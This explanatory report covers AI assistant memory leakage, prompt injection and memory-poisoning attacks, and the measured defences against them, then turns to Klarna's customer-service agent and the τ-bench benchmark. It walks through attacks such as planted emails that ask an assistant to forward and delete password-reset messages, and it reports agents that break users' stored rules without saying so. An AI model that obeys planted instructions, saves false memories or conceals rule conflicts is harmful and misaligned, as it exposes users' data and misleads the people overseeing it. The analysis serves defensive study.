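The simplest way to reduce leakage is to retrieve fewer memories. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models with questions designed to provoke leaks. When models saw every memory, details from an unrelated part of the user's life affected 56.2% of answers. Retrieving only memories that closely resembled the question cut this to 24.4%. But the models then failed to use a helpful memory in 71.3% of the cases that called for one, up from 23.3%. Someone who has told an assistant about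 a bad knee would often have to mention it again when asking for a hiking route.

Sorting the memories worked better than removing them. When the researchers grouped them under headings such as health, employment and finance, and let the sorting model add others, leakage fell by 8.8 percentage points on average. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, to 20.7%. The improvement is modest because the model still receives every memory and the headings are only more text. Sorting barely affected models' tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs when those beliefs are stored in memory.

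Separate memory stores would set a firmer limit. A medical practice could keep one store for each patient and have its software open only the store of the patient who is writing. Patient A's history then couldn't reach Patient B, however similar their questions. *PiSAs* (2026) tested the opposite arrangement, a memory shared by several people's agents. The rate at which information reached someone who shouldn't see it rose from 14.9–28.0% without memory to 35.6–50.0% with it.

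Memories about different parts of one person's life are harder to separate. An assistant booking dinner may need to tell the restaurant about an allergy stored under health. It could ask the user before taking a detail from another store, which would add a prompt only in those cases.

Expiry is attractive because the safety of the design that kept only recent messages stayed flat as the history grew. But that study didn't measure usefulness, so it doesn't show what the design lost by forgetting. Forgetting could also make an agent less safe. *PerMemSafe* tests whether agents avoid advice that is safe for most people but dangerous for a particular user because of something that came up earlier in a long series of conversations. Even the best agent was safe only about half the time. An assistant that forgets a nut allergy after 90 days is more dangerous than one that remembers it. It makes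 more sense to set expiry by type, so that a delivery address lapses when the user moves and an allergy stays until the user deletes it.

Letting users read and edit an agent's memory barely reduces its usefulness, and OpenClaw already allows this because it stores memories in text files. Users could fix a wrong address this way. It would do less to prevent the leaks in these experiments, because most of the entries involved were true and looked harmless on their own, and few people will read 15,000 words of notes.

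Users also can't tell from reading a memory whether the agent follows it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested three models with a stored user preference that contradicted a developer's procedure. In one type of conflict, the user had forbidden an action without approval and the procedure required it immediately. Across all types of conflict, the agent disclosed nothing about the contradiction in 89% of 1,383 runs. A user could find their rule stored exactly as they had stated it and not know that the agent had just broken it. A more useful display would list the memories the agent retrieved for a proposed action, and any stored rule that conflicts with the action, next to it on the approval card.

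## Instructions planted in what an assistant reads and remembers

Ordinary memories can make an agent less safe even when nobody intends harm. Outsiders can also try to mislead an assistant, which only requires getting it to read text they wrote. If it reads email, anyone who knows the user's address can try.

### One stream of text

A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from its data. A mail program that receives the sentence "delete all your messages" treats it as text to display and deletes nothing.

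A language model has no such separation. It receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the email the agent has just opened as a single sequence of tokens. Products label the parts, for example with markers that show where the user's message starts, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a stranger's. This training makes the right behaviour likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a prompt injection succeeds when the model follows the stranger's instructions anyway.

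Simon Willison was one of the people who came up with the term in 2022. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types text into a website's form and the site's database runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable method for language models, which are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language. Users also want assistants to follow some of the instructions in emails, such as a host's request to reply by Friday with any allergies.

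### When a planted instruction is dangerous

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave users a simple test. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away.

Suppose someone pastes an untrusted web page into a chatbot that can only reply, and asks for a summary. The conversation may contain private details, but the chatbot can't send them anywhere. An instruction planted in the page could still distort the summary or insert a fraudulent phone number, which would do harm only if the user relied on it.

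Many products that people think of as chatbots now do more than chat. An ordinary conversation with Claude can draw on memories of earlier ones and open web pages, and opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site. Anthropic had restricted which addresses Claude could open, but Ayush Paul found a gap and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer, as Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

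An email assistant meets all three conditions through one connection. The inbox holds private data, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can send messages. In Willison's example, an attacker's email asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. The attacker could use those messages to take over other accounts, and the user would see no sign in the inbox that the messages had arrived. An attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out.

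Willison's test covers only data theft, so passing it doesn't make an agent safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files, buy things or write to its own memory could do damage without sending any private data to the attacker.

Criminals have begun to try such attacks. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). It isn't known how often an assistant complied.

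### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

Legitimate businesses have been planting instructions too. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If the assistant saves this to memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

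Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind. They came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, such as health, finance and legal services. Free software for adding such buttons was already being marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

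These are figures for attempts, and Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone received different advice as a result. It found that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and said several behaviours people had reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. Its story about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on the advice of a manipulated assistant is hypothetical. Fifty examples in two months is a small number, although the count presumably leaves out buttons that people encountered only on the web.

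Unlike an instruction hidden in an email, the request planted by these buttons appears where the user normally types, so even an assistant that distrusts everything on a web page would have reason to treat it as the user's own words. But the user has a chance to notice it. Microsoft advises people to check where such links lead, look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This works only if people look, and they could easily mistake a note that some website is a good source on personal finance for a preference they once expressed.

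An assistant with permission to buy could act on such a note directly, which gives sellers a stronger reason to plant one.

### How often a planted memory works

Microsoft's report left open how often assistants save planted memories and act on them. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) measured both. The simulated attacker controlled part of a document that the user asked an assistant to process, such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code. The attacker couldn't see the assistant's memory and took no part in later conversations.

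The attack works only if the assistant saves a false memory about the user, the software retrieves it in a later session, and the model then acts on it. The researchers tested six models at each stage. To test the first stage, they combined documents with 700 false memories, 500 about the user's preferences, beliefs or character and 200 about what an agent should do, such as where to upload exported files. Another model judged whether each saved memory kept the attacker's meaning.

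| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false rule about actions | Acted on a retrieved rule in a related task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The first two columns describe assistants in which the model decides what to save. When a separate memory manager decided, every model's rates were lower, but five of the six assistants still saved more than half of the false preferences. The product around the model also affected what was saved, as GPT-5.5 saved fewer planted memories in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

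The memory manager retrieved a planted memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. A false rule about uploads might therefore have no effect for weeks, until the user exports a file. By then, the user is unlikely to connect the problem with a document the assistant once read.

The last column gives the paper's most prominent result, that models acted on planted memories 60% to 89% of the time once they had retrieved them for a related task. Over all three stages, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. The 3.0% is presumably for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saved few of the false rules. For unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5%.

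The results also assume a capable attacker, since Pulipaka and colleagues refined their attack automatically before measuring it. A simpler attack from earlier research got GPT-5.5 to save only 4.2% of the false preferences, although it worked on DeepSeek 79.0% of the time. The researchers then tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The trial confirms that the weakness exists in real products, but it can't show how often an untested attack would succeed, because it used only attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

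Simple defences gave uneven protection. Most of them added more text to what the model reads:

- **A plain instruction** not to save memories from documents barely helped GPT-5.4, which still saved 96.8% of the false preferences.
- **Instructions that software had optimised** cut the rate to 6.2% or less for all six models. When the researchers let the attack adapt to these instructions, it rose again to 64.6% for Kimi and to between 21.8% and 25.2% for DeepSeek, for which the paper gives both figures.
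- **Labels marking outside text as untrusted**, together with a strict reminder, stopped the attack completely on Claude and Gemini and held it below 5% on GPT-5.5 and Kimi. GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6% of the false preferences and DeepSeek 78.8%.

An assistant could also ask the user before it saves anything to memory while reading someone else's document. This would add few requests for confirmation, because people rarely want an article to change what their assistant remembers about them.

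### Training and filters

AI companies now train their models to resist planted instructions. OpenAI generates attacks with an automated system called GPT-Red and trains its models to withstand them while still completing the user's task. In OpenAI's own tests of attacks hidden in outside content, the share its model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In another test, agents came across a simulated message board full of improper instructions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

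Gray Swan, a company that organises public competitions in attacking AI agents, has a benchmark that reuses about 1,800 of the competitors' attacks, which are designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. The benchmark estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in a given number of attempts. In early September 2026, Anthropic reported 0.1% for one attempt against Fable 5.1 and 1.0% for 15. OpenAI reported 8.5% for 15 attempts against Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' results are only roughly comparable, because they used slightly different sets of attacks and ran their models with different safeguards.

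Fable 5.1 did worst when operating a computer through its screen, with a rate of 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. Instinct and Muse operate web pages for their users, so the average over all tasks may make assistants like these look safer than they are.

As a second layer of defense, many of Anthropic's products use software that inspects each tool result for planted instructions before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode also checks the model's proposed actions. Anthropic tested these filters in a browser, with ten attack attempts in each of 110 situations. Without the filters, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with auto mode none did. However, the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, so attacks designed for Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

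Of those 29 successful attacks, 21 came after a different safeguard had intervened. To prevent misuse by users, Anthropic's software can pass a conversation to an older model when it appears to touch on dangerous biology or hacking. The older model was usually the one that followed the attacker's instructions, so the safeguard made some users more vulnerable to these attacks.

Filters also do worse against an attacker who can practise. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the filter on tool results and 12.80% with it. Even with the filter, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than real conditions, since attackers seldom know the system they are targeting and repeated failures may expose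 them. With a mass-market assistant, though, an attacker can open an account and practise on it unnoticed, without knowing what is in any victim's inbox.

### Why a small rate still matters

Willison distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. An attacker can search for the one approach in twenty that works and then use only that, whereas a machine part that fails one time in twenty does so more or less at random.

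Even without such a search, the chance that some attack succeeds grows with the number of attacks. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. OpenAI's 99.79% leaves a *p* of 0.21%, so the chance of at least one success is about 19% after 100 attacks and 88% after 1,000.

Real attacks aren't independent, because in some situations every attempt fails and in others attacks succeed easily. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. The formula, which assumes independence, would have put the rate after 200 attempts at nearly 100%.

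Nobody knows how many attacks an ordinary inbox receives. If an assistant read 100 emails a day and one in 1,000 contained an attack as good as those in OpenAI's tests, it would face about 36 attacks a year, with a 7% chance that at least one would succeed. One user might accept that risk, but a million users would include roughly 70,000 victims. Most real attacks would probably be cruder, which would lower the figure. Attackers reusing successful emails would raise it, since millions of people use the same model and an email that works on one assistant has a good chance of working on others.

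Someone who uses a chatbot might paste in a few documents a week, whereas an email assistant takes in text from strangers all day.

### Approval gates under attack

With an approval gate, an attacker must get past the user as well as the model. A study Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests this may not be difficult. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic found that auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. The difference is large, although Anthropic has an interest in fewer approval prompts, and testers may approve commands more readily in a paid session than when their own files are at stake.

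Approval gates also leave open some routes that look harmless, such as emails sent only to the assistant's own user. Willison described in May 2026 how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send such emails without approval. The emails could include images stored on other websites, and loading those images when the user opened the message could pass data to an attacker. Google's CC, which can email only its user, relies on a similar limit, so its safety depends partly on how the mail program displays the message.

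Instructing the model to ask for approval is a weaker measure. OpenAI tested one such policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. The policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the more careful Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks didn't improve.

### Restricting what untrusted text can trigger

Another approach assumes that someone will eventually deceive the model and limits what it can do when that happens. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, restricts the network requests ChatGPT could use to send data out. Planted text can still distort an answer, but an attacker has fewer ways to use it to extract data. The limits are fixed rules, so an attacker can't persuade a model to drop them. OpenAI's security chief said the mode is for people at elevated risk and makes ChatGPT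 less useful. Willison took the mode's existence as a sign that the default settings don't reliably protect users from a determined attacker.

A more selective design tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what it may trigger. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every tool label its data as private or public and as trusted or untrusted, and declare what it can do, such as write to the outside world. Software separate from the model would check these labels before each tool call and, depending on the developer's rules, allow the call, block it, ask the user or require a further step.

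Their example has no attacker. A user enters a calendar appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the other participants the reason. A filter might miss this if it didn't recognise the appointment's title as sensitive. Under the proposed rules, the software would keep the title out of the email unless the user agreed, because it came from a private calendar entry.

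The same rules could block an emailed request for the user's password-reset messages. The attacker isn't entitled to see those private messages, so the software would not send them, however persuasive the email was. Meta's Sentinel also checks what leaves the machine, but a check on outgoing content has to rely on whether a message looks suspicious unless it also tracks where the contents came from.

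Once a stranger's email is in a language model's context window, it may influence anything the model writes afterwards. A strict system would therefore have to treat the rest of the session as untrusted. The assistant then couldn't use the calendar when replying to a new client, which would make it of little use. A looser system has to estimate which text influenced which action, and it can be wrong. The labels are another weak point, because people have to write them and the maker of a dishonest tool could supply false ones.

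Doshi and colleagues have tested their design only as a mathematical model and have not yet built it into a working agent. A program searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. The researchers also limit their proposal to agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to write precise rules for an assistant meant to do everything.

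Memory would make such a system harder to build. If an assistant saves a fact from a stranger's document, the label has to stay attached through every later summary and edit. If the label gets lost, the planted memory will look like something the user said.

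## Klarna's AI assistant and the return to human staff

Klarna's AI assistant is a customer service agent, unlike OpenClaw, Instinct and Muse, which are personal assistants. Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later or in instalments, has published figures about the assistant since its first month. Fifteen months after the launch, the company decided to hire people for customer service again.

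### The first month

On 27 February 2024 Klarna announced that the assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page about the launch, lists the results:

- 2.3 million conversations, across 23 markets and more than 35 languages
- work equal to that of 700 full-time staff
- less than 2 minutes for a customer to resolve a problem, compared with 11 minutes before
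- 25% fewer repeat inquiries
- customer satisfaction on a par with human staff
- an estimated $40 million added to Klarna's profit in 2024.

Outside suppliers provided Klarna's customer service staff, so the company didn't dismiss 700 employees of its own. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024) that the company had needed 3,000 of these workers on average and now needed just over 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between Klarna's budget for the suppliers and what it now expected to pay them.

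The assistant therefore handled two-thirds of the chats but less than a quarter of the staff's work. Klarna also takes phone calls, and the chats that still went to people were probably the longer ones. This makes the assistant's 2 minutes less impressive compared with the staff's 11, because the staff's average dates from when they handled both easy and hard questions.

The figure of 700 workers is hard to interpret. It implies that each would have handled about 3,300 conversations a month. Handling them one at a time, at 11 minutes each, would take 600 hours. Staff can run several chats at once, and the 11 minutes may include waiting, but many of the 2.3 million conversations must have been very short. In August 2025 Siemiatkowski put the assistant's work at about 1.3 million "errands" a month, equal to the work of about 800 people, according to OODA Loop. That is about 1,600 per person,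 half the earlier number. Klarna may count errands differently from conversations, so the two figures are little help in judging whether the assistant's workload grew.

Fintech Takes (2025) found in Klarna's stock market filing that the company's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The larger of the two falls came before the assistant existed. The assistant may still have saved what Klarna claimed, because the value of purchases through Klarna grew by 27% over those two years and costs could otherwise have risen.

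### What the assistant handles and what staff handle

The assistant deals with refunds, returns, payment problems, cancellations, disputes and invoice errors, according to ITPro's *Klarna’s AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people*. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that it resolves customers' issues on its own, whereas an earlier tool only helped staff to do so. It is unclear from these descriptions how much authority the assistant has. Dealing with a refund can mean explaining when the money will arrive, which a chatbot could do, or instructing Klarna's systems to pay it. When Klarna first tried out the assistant, the assistant couldn't tell people why the company had turned them down for certain services.

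According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, customers can ask for a human agent or request a callback through the website if the assistant can't resolve their issue. First-line teams handle simple complaints, and a specialist team handles complex ones. Klarna aims to resolve the vast majority of complaints within seven days. Staff can offer payment holidays and repayment plans, waive fees, and write off a balance when a customer's circumstances warrant it.

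If the software decides when the assistant "cannot resolve" an issue, it may close a case that the customer considers unresolved, either because the customer disagrees with a correct answer or because the assistant gave a wrong one that sounded final. An always-visible button for reaching a human avoids this problem by letting the customer decide.

### Hiring people again

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski acknowledged that Klarna had gone "too far" in automating customer service and said it would resume hiring human agents, according to Contrary Research. CX Today reported that he said too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and that customers had to know "there will always be a human if you want".

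Some of the press treated this as a retreat from AI, and Klarna objected. It told Forbes it was combining AI with high-quality human support and had no plans to abandon either. In August Siemiatkowski said the company was giving AI more work and that the new staff would take on higher-end conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced.

Later figures support him on this point. In November 2025 he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim as 800 agents. Siemiatkowski also expected Klarna's own workforce, which doesn't include the outsourced agents, to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 because the company wouldn't replace people who left. Klarna has adjusted its approach, but there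 is no sign that it has given the assistant's routine work back to people.

In the same month as Siemiatkowski's admission about quality, Klarna reported that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction, down from $0.32 two years earlier, and that satisfaction had remained steady since the assistant's introduction, according to CX Dive (2025). If Siemiatkowski was right, the satisfaction score did not reflect a decline serious enough to change the company's hiring. One likely reason is that the decline affected a minority of customers with difficult problems, whose ratings have little effect on the average.

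### Closed chats and solved problems

Companies often judge a service agent by its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a member of staff. CX Today warns that rewarding containment above all may make the agent less likely to pass customers to staff when it should. This example, with invented numbers, shows how the rate can improve while service gets worse. A company receives 1,000 chats a month, each about a different customer's problem. After the first month, it makes the button for reaching a person harder to find.

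| | First month | Second month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chats closed without a person | 500 | 800 |
| Problems solved in those chats | 450 | 560 |
| Chats passed to staff | 500 | 200 |
| Problems solved by staff | 450 | 180 |
| **Containment rate** | **50%** | **80%** |
| **Problems solved in total** | **900** | **740** |
| Customers with unsolved problems who try again | 60 of 100 | 52 of 260 |
| Survey replies that report a solved problem | 270 of 275 (98%) | 222 of 235 (94%) |

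The company saves the cost of 300 staff conversations, and 160 more customers go without help. Repeat contacts fall by 13%, because most of the people the agent failed to help see no point in asking it again. The survey result falls by only four percentage points because, in this example, 30% of customers with solved problems answer the survey but only 5% of the others do. Someone who has closed the chat in frustration is unlikely to fill in a form.

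Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is open to the same doubt. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* pointed out at the time that some people may have been avoiding the chatbot. They may also have gone to the shop that sold them the goods, or to their bank. But a clear and correct first answer would also reduce repeat inquiries, and the published figure doesn't distinguish between these causes.

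Klarna also surveys customers after they contact first-line support by phone or chat. It asks how satisfied they were and whether Klarna resolved their reason for getting in touch, which it calls "contact resolution". Contact resolution is a better measure than containment because it depends on the customer's view. But a customer who has just read "your refund is on its way" will probably report success, even if the refund never arrives. Satisfaction can also mislead, since people may like a wrong answer or dislike a correct refusal.

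Satisfaction with the assistant is claimed to be "on par" with satisfaction with human staff. But if the assistant keeps the easy questions and staff get angry customers with complicated disputes, equal scores would suggest that the staff are doing the better job. A fair comparison would send a random sample of similar requests to the assistant and to staff. Klarna could then check its records a few weeks later to see whether refunds had arrived or incorrect fees had been removed. Klarna tracks various measures of its effect on consumers but, according to its annual report, has not yet set time-bound targets for outcomes.

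### Adoption elsewhere

Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026) reports that 66% of customer service organisations use agentic AI, up from 39% a year earlier. The company surveyed 3,075 service professionals in 13 countries in March and April 2026. Of these, 41% were managers, 39% dealt with customers and 20% worked in service operations. Only a fifth came from businesses with 300 employees or fewer.

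Salesforce sells service agents and presented the results as evidence that such agents have "moved from promise to proof" (Salesforce, 2026). Respondents didn't know who had commissioned the survey, which removes one source of bias. However, they were describing their own employers, and some may have counted a simple chatbot as an agent. The 66% also includes agents that only staff use. Among organisations with agents, 77% use them both internally and with customers, so at least half of those surveyed seem to have agents that deal with customers.

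The survey is much weaker evidence about how customers fare. Respondents said agents had improved customer satisfaction more than any other measure, but they work for the companies that deploy the agents. They also overestimate their customers' trust in AI. While 65% said their customers fully trust it, the research firm Metrigy found in early 2026 that fewer than 44% of consumers trust AI to handle their customer service needs.

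Metrigy's other results are more favourable. AI service exceeded the expectations of 73% of healthcare customers, 69% of financial services customers and 64% of retail customers. Salesforce chose which findings to quote, and low expectations are easy to exceed, but the figures suggest that many people have had a better experience than they expected. In an earlier survey, from December 2023, the research firm Gartner found that 64% of 5,728 customers would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. Agents have since improved a great deal, but better answers don't remove that worry.

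Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse a decision to replace staff with AI more directly than Klarna did. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying call volumes were rising and the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that the jobs were not redundant and that it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors.

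Even if the bank's figure was accurate, it may have been a poor basis for the decision. If a bot takes 2,000 short calls a week, the remaining calls are longer on average, and demand can grow for other reasons. The bank needed to know how many hours of work remained for staff. Its staff had a union that could contradict the bank's account from inside the call centre. Customers who hang up have no such representative, and Klarna's outsourced workers were further from the decision than the bank's own employees.

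### Who gains when a customer gives up

A personal assistant fails at its job if it can't get its user a refund, but a company's service agent may save the company money by not resolving the same request. The company avoids the refund if the customer gives up, and it avoids the cost of having a person handle the conversation whether or not the problem is solved. In Salesforce's report, an executive at the software company Smarsh describes "deflecting nearly 68% of calls" as a phenomenal win, but that figure doesn't show how many of those callers got what they needed.

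Klarna has a conflict of interest because it earns money when customers pay late. Fintech Takes calculated from the company's filing that consumer service revenue, which consists mainly of reminder fees, made up 16% of its transaction and service revenue in 2024, up from 12% in 2022. That works out at roughly $340 million, or 12% of Klarna's total revenue. Klarna keeps the fee when a customer who could have had it waived never reaches anyone able to waive it. Nothing published suggests that Klarna designed the assistant with this in mind, but a team trying only to cut service costs could produce the same result.

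Call centres had the same conflict long before AI, and long hold times are a familiar result. Agents reduce part of it, because an extra conversation with an agent costs very little and the company has less reason to make people wait for an answer. A person with the authority to make an exception is still expensive. The company can also control an agent more tightly than its staff. A human worker may take pity on a caller and depart from the script. One change to an agent's instructions, such as "offer a callback only if the customer asks twice", affects every conversation that day.

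Competition may limit how far companies go. On its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, Klarna (2025) argued that AI agents will soon make it easy for people to move their data and preferences between providers, so the companies that customers trust will do best. Personal assistants could also help by waiting on hold for their users. Muse already calls customer service lines.

Klarna now also offers an assistant that acts for customers. Klarna's *Von Rücksendungen bis hin zu Restaurantreservierungen* (2026), a November press release, describes a personal assistant that shops, books tables and handles returns through WhatsApp and iMessage. So far it is open only to a small group. If a user asks it to contest a Klarna reminder fee, Klarna will be responsible for the agents on both sides of the dispute.

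### Customers in debt, in distress or with unusual problems

A service agent's overall success rate doesn't show which customers it serves worst. Suppose that 1% of the 1.3 million requests Klarna's assistant handles each month come from people in serious financial difficulty, and that it fails half of them. Those failures would lower the overall success rate by only half a percentage point, but they would leave 6,500 people a month without help they urgently needed.

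Klarna's policy for vulnerable customers relies on employees, whom it trains to recognise signs such as illness, bereavement or low confidence with money, and to judge what support to offer. Someone who asks when a payment is due may be about to miss it. An experienced worker might notice the hesitation and ask a further question, whereas an agent may give the correct date and close the chat as a success. A well-designed agent could ask too, but the company would have to want it to, even though the answer may lead to a payment holiday or a write-off.

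Agents can also fail because a customer's unusual problem fits none of the categories they were built to handle, such as when a parcel went to a dead relative's address or a former partner opened the account. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) that customers with complex problems can get stuck in loops of unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person. A chatbot that can only reply is more likely to leave a customer stuck than one that can act, since it can't correct the account even when it identifies the problem correctly. Giving a service agent more authority would help some of these customers, provided it applies the company's rules consistently. The benchmark τ-bench is designed to test that consistency.

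The assistant also serves some disadvantaged customers better than a call centre did. Siemiatkowski said its support for 35 languages is a huge improvement for immigrants. It also answers at night, and some people find it easier to tell a machine that they can't pay. These customers may still need a person later in the conversation, ideally one who can read their earlier messages so they don't have to explain again.

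### Laws on reaching a person

In Salesforce's survey, 77% of companies with customer-facing AI let customers ask for a human at any point, but almost a quarter apparently don't. Several governments have decided to require companies to offer this option.

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, came into force on 28 December 2025 and gave companies twelve months to adapt, until the end of this month. It covers large companies and providers of essential services such as energy, transport and telecoms. These companies may not rely on automated systems alone, and customers can ask to speak to a person. The law also requires companies to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. This requirement matters because a company could otherwise offer a human but keep the customer waiting for an hour.

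The European Union's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers most "buy now, pay later" lending. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, the person can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision. This right would help a customer whom Klarna had turned down for credit, but it doesn't cover complaints about a missing refund.

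US Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The bill would require companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI and to transfer customers to a human agent in the United States on request. To protect jobs, it would also require companies to notify the government before moving call centre work abroad, and those that moved it could lose access to federal grants and loans. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

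None of these rules ensures that the person who answers has the power to change the agent's decision. A company could comply by hiring a few people who only read that decision out. Klarna's arrangements are useful to a customer in debt because staff have discretion to waive a fee or write off a balance. A law that protected access to someone with that kind of authority would be harder to write than one that guaranteed access to a human.

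## τ-bench: whether a service agent follows the rules every time

A service agent that can refund an order or rebook a flight has to apply the company's rules correctly, and two customers with the same request should get the same result. Outsiders can't tell from Klarna's published measures whether its assistant does this, because they don't know what the right outcome of each chat was. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a company, so that they know the correct result of every request in advance.

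A widely used test of this kind is Sierra's *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which is set in an imaginary online shop and an imaginary airline. The τ (tau) stands for "tool-agent-user" interaction.

### One airline task

The airline's database contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a written policy a few pages long and 13 tools, six of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

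In one task the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May. She wants the cheapest economy seat that leaves no earlier than 11 a.m., and prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop. She has three bags, wants no insurance and hopes to pay with her two travel certificates. If the airline accepts only one, she wants to use the larger and put the rest on a particular card. She gives only the information the agent asks for.

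OpenAI's GPT-4o completed the task roughly as follows.

1. **Lookup.** The agent asks for her user ID and travel plans, then opens her profile. She is a gold member with certificates worth $100 and $250.
2. **Search.** The direct flights leave at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., which she rejects as too early. The agent searches again and offers two evening routes through Atlanta. She takes the cheaper one, at $255.
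3. **Policy.** She asks to use both certificates. The policy allows one per booking, so the agent proposes the $250 certificate and $5 on her card.
4. **Confirmation.** The policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to the database. The agent lists the details and she agrees.
5. **Booking.** The agent makes one tool call with the flights, the passenger, both payments and three free bags.

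Software then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The agent passes if the two are identical, though in some tasks its messages must also contain certain facts, such as the amount of a refund. The conversation can take any course. This method works only if each task has a single correct result, so Mia Li's instructions cover even the choice of certificate.

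The airline's software would not have caught most mistakes. It rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but it lets the agent decide how many bags to charge for. It would also change the flights on a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. τ-bench therefore mostly tests whether a model obeys limits that exist only as text, like the one that failed to protect Summer Yue's inbox.

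An agent could get a perfect score without giving customers a good deal. The airline's policy lets the agent give some passengers on a cancelled flight a $100 certificate, but only if they complain and explicitly ask for compensation. An agent that offered it unprompted would fail the task.

### Eight attempts at the same task

An average success rate doesn't show whether the agent treats identical requests alike. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. To estimate it, they run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*:

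pass^k = the average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

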